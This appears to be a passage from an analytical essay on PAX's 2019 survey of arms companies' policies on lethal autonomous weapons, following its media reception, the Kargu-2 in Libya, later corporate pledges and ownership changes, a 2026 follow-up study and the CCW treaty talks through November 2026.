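PAX published *Slippery Slope* in November 2019, in the same week as the CCW states' annual meeting in Geneva. In an opinion article that Inter Press Service distributed on 11 November, PAX used the survey to argue for a treaty, calling new international law the most effective way to prevent lethal autonomous weapons. It wrote that the industry was moving quickly towards more autonomy while a handful of countries stalled the debate, and that the Geneva meeting would show whether states could avert "a disastrous revolution in warfare".

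The article overstated one result. Slijper had named ten companies that worked on the most relevant technologies without clear policies on human control, but in the version on Global Issues, PAX applied that description to all thirty high-concern companies.

Other organisations publicised the report within days. On 12 November, the blog War News Updates relayed the Quartz article in *Defense Firms Are On Track To Make Killer Robots A Reality* (2019). A day later IMI, a German group critical of the military, published a short notice, *Autonome Systeme* (2019), which highlighted the conclusion that fully autonomous weapons were no longer a big step away. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, reproduced PAX's press release, including its overstated claims about the Kargu and the Mini Harpy. Stop Killer Robots put the whole report on its website.

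All three notices led with the weapons, although PAX had rated companies' policies. PAX's press release encouraged this by warning that killer robots were being developed "despite assurances from some companies that they will not do so". This was an odd complaint, because the rating rewarded such assurances. The coverage shows that PAX's warning spread, but it is not evidence that any company changed its policy.

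### What PAX asked of companies and states

Slijper addressed his formal recommendations only to companies. He said they should commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons, citing as an example a 2018 pledge by artificial intelligence companies and researchers, published by the Future of Life Institute. They should also build meaningful human control into the design of weapons, and adopt a policy backed by ethics committees and contract clauses, especially in contracts with defence ministries and other arms producers. He said employees should know what they are working on and be free to discuss their concerns.

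He wanted states to ban the weapons before they came into use. Without a ban, he expected an arms race to push "less responsible companies" into removing the human from the decision.

A company can set up an ethics committee on its own, but a contract clause needs the customer's agreement. In the replies that Slijper quotes, none of the four best-practice companies mentions such a clause. Milrem relied on choosing partners that shared its values, but a clause would have given it something to enforce if a partner's values changed.

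### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the opinion article, PAX wrote that the Kargu "may very soon cross the threshold" to a weapon without meaningful human control. Sixteen months later, many readers thought it had crossed that threshold.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported in March 2021 on the previous year's fighting. The Tripoli government's forces had driven back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

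The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and attacked a person on its own. It wrote of drones "or" autonomous weapons, so its account does not settle which carried out a particular attack. It described how the weapons were programmed but not which mode their operators used, and it did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed autonomously. A munition that needs no data link might select its own target, or it might fly to coordinates that a person has entered, as STM's promotional video had advertised.

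STM's chief executive denied that the drone could act alone, telling Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. PAX had asked for this kind of explanation in 2019, and under PAX's rules it might have moved STM out of the high-concern class. But the explanation leaves open when the operator presses the button, so it could also describe a weapon that chooses its target after the operator presses the button at launch.

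The panel also treated the Kargu-2's transfer to Libya as a breach of the embargo. PAX had excluded export destinations from its ratings, so they did not reflect this risk.

Reports from later wars have the same weakness of describing capability rather than use. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* gives data that put the number of Veter drones Russia had deployed to Ukraine at about 3,000 and describe them as capable of detecting and engaging targets autonomously. Campaigners say that armed forces have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza, but according to Swissinfo, neither the UN nor the International Committee of the Red Cross could confirm in August 2026 that anyone had ever used one.

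Battlefield evidence may never confirm that a weapon selected its own target, because the wreck of a loitering munition looks much the same whether a person or a program made the choice. An investigator would need the weapon's software settings or its operator's records, which PAX also lacked in 2019.

### New owners and withdrawn promises

Milrem and Arquus, whose policies PAX had rated best practice, have both changed owners since 2019. EDGE, a state-owned arms group from the United Arab Emirates, took a majority stake in Milrem in 2023. Volvo sold Arquus to the Belgian group John Cockerill in 2024.

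Neither sale proves that the policy changed. But Milrem could choose its partners for their values, and it has much less say over the values of a majority owner. The report rates Volvo as best practice, but Volvo no longer owns the business whose policy earned that rating.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons from its principles. The pledge had earned the company a best-practice rating in PAX's technology survey. No law or outside contract had required Google to keep the pledge.

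The pledge had also allowed much military work while it lasted. When PAX published the technology survey, *Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'* (Ahmed, 2019) quoted the question of why companies like Amazon and Microsoft were not denying that they were developing these weapons. Three years later Google's parent company, Alphabet, won a share of the $9 billion successor to the JEDI cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. This didn't break Google's pledge, since a cloud contract is not a weapon. But by then companies from both the best and worst classes of the technology survey were suppliers to the same military programme.

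Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, demanded that the Pentagon not use its programmes for lethal autonomous weapons or internal surveillance, a condition close to the contract clause Slijper had recommended. The Pentagon dropped the company from a contract for generative artificial intelligence and designated it a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), a federal appeals court let the designation stand in September 2026. A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

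Anthropic set a limit without waiting for a treaty, as PAX had hoped companies would. But the case shows that a customer can punish the supplier and buy elsewhere. An arms producer that sells almost only to defence ministries would have even more to lose.

### The 2026 study by PAX and Privacy International

In June 2026 PAX returned to the subject in a study with Privacy International, a British organisation that campaigns against surveillance. Slijper again wrote the study, which covers both technology companies and arms producers. He profiled companies mainly through their military contracts, products and business ties. He did not send out a questionnaire or sort companies into classes of concern.

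One reason for surveying arms and technology companies together was that the two industries had become hard to separate. PAX's *When algorithms go to war*, a summary of the study, gives the example of Nvidia, which works with Lockheed Martin and Elbit and whose chips are in both Russian drones and American fighter jets. It also describes how Anduril and Palantir, two younger American companies, successfully challenged the established arms producers. Anduril makes loitering munitions and is developing combat aircraft to fly alongside crewed ones. Neither company was among the fifty arms producers PAX rated in 2019, when it still surveyed technology companies separately.

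Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* finds that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". Slijper considers voluntary policies easy to reverse, and Google's withdrawn pledge is good evidence for that.

The arms producers he profiles are the five largest: BAE Systems, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX (formerly Raytheon). PAX had assessed all five in 2019, and their entries differed a good deal. For General Dynamics, PAX listed only underwater vehicles. Lockheed Martin's entry covered the LRASM missile and a project to team crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Northrop Grumman's covered a combat drone, a surveillance drone, an unmanned helicopter and swarm technology. Raytheon's was the most varied, with cruise missiles, air-defence systems such as the Patriot, and swarms.

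In 2019, BAE had endorsed "human input" and Northrop Grumman had denied developing lethal autonomous weapons, while the other three had not answered. This difference matters little in the 2026 study. Slijper knows of no arms company that limits its contracts with the US government for such weapons. The two companies' answers are consistent with this, since neither had said it would turn down a contract. QinetiQ, which the study does not profile, might be an exception if its group-wide ban still applies.

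Under the new method, a company can no longer improve its profile with a well-worded letter, and PAX no longer has to interpret silence or a bounced email. Contracts have dates, values and customers that readers can check. The study can also cover decision-support systems, which analyse data and suggest targets to people. PAX's 2019 definition left these out because a person formally makes the decision to attack. But a person who hurriedly approves a long list of machine-generated targets may have no more control than a Mini Harpy operator with seconds to act.

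Contracts, however, are a poor guide to human control over a particular weapon. The value of a cloud contract does not show whether a missile picks its own target or whether an operator can call it off. PAX could at least ask companies about this in its questionnaire. Their answers also gave outsiders statements they can still quote against a company, whereas profiling companies from public records produces no new commitments.

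The 2026 profiles don't sort companies into classes, so PAX also lost a direct way to compare them. Companies no longer have a better class to aim for. "High concern" was a crude label, but Lockheed Martin could see that Leonardo had a better one and what Leonardo had done to get it.

The biggest loss is continuity with the 2019 report. The study deliberately concentrates on the largest companies, with a brief look at China, so it does not profile the makers of the Harpy, the Kargu or the Super aEgis II turret, or any of the four best-practice companies. PAX therefore cannot use it to show whether the policies it praised in 2019 survived or affected the weapons. Asking the same fifty companies the same two questions again, alongside the new research, would have been an easy way to find out.

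The demands have become tougher since 2019, when Slijper asked companies for commitments and internal safeguards. PAX and Privacy International now want companies to stop developing or selling autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They also want companies to stop supplying any artificial intelligence for the use of force until binding rules and effective safeguards exist. Until then, they want states to suspend their use of such systems, including those that support decisions.

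Slijper made no recommendations to investors and banks in 2019, but they should demand guarantees from the companies they finance. This could influence arms producers that don't worry about consumers, although investors would still find it difficult to check a guarantee because the software is secret.

### The treaty talks after 2019

The talks in Geneva moved more slowly than the companies. In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on rules after opposition from states including Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. In 2023 the states gave their group of experts the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records. This meant the experts could draft the contents of an agreement before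 anyone had decided whether it would be binding.

The Dutch chair of the group developed a "rolling text" from 2024. By March 2026 the proposed wording was "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. It combined "judgment", the American term, with "control", which most states had preferred in 2019. This would give PAX a better standard for comparing companies than it had in 2019, but "context appropriate" leaves room for dispute. The maker of an anti-radar munition could argue that, in its context, choosing the search area is enough human judgment and control.

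Support for negotiations grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. That autumn the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a draft resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution called on the CCW states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It did not itself open negotiations, and many governments could vote for it without accepting a ban.

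According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's description of lethal autonomous weapons, its statement that the law requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. It also complained that Russia and the United States, among others, had weakened the text. By its count, 76 states now supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of the treaty's members. These figures are not directly comparable with the thirty states that had called for a ban in 2019, because a state can favour negotiations and still oppose a ban.

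The delegate from Turkey, which owns STM, called the experts' text "a significant achievement" and a solid basis for further work, according to another United Nations transcript. Two months later, Turkey was among the states that resisted binding rules.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued informally to get round the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of reporting by Politico and NPR, cites two EU diplomats who said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Austria and others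 that wanted firm rules softened their positions in the last hours for fear of getting nothing.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 CCW states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. A group of government experts is to report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the work to clarify which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under regulation.

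States now have an instrument to draft and a text to start from, which is more than they had managed in 2019. But they have not agreed to ban anything, and any state can still block the result in 2028. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome.

Twenty-nine of the fifty companies PAX rated in 2019 are based in Russia or the states that the diplomats named, including the United States. A treaty made by other governments would not bind these states unless they joined. Demand is also growing from the largest customer, the Pentagon, which set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference.
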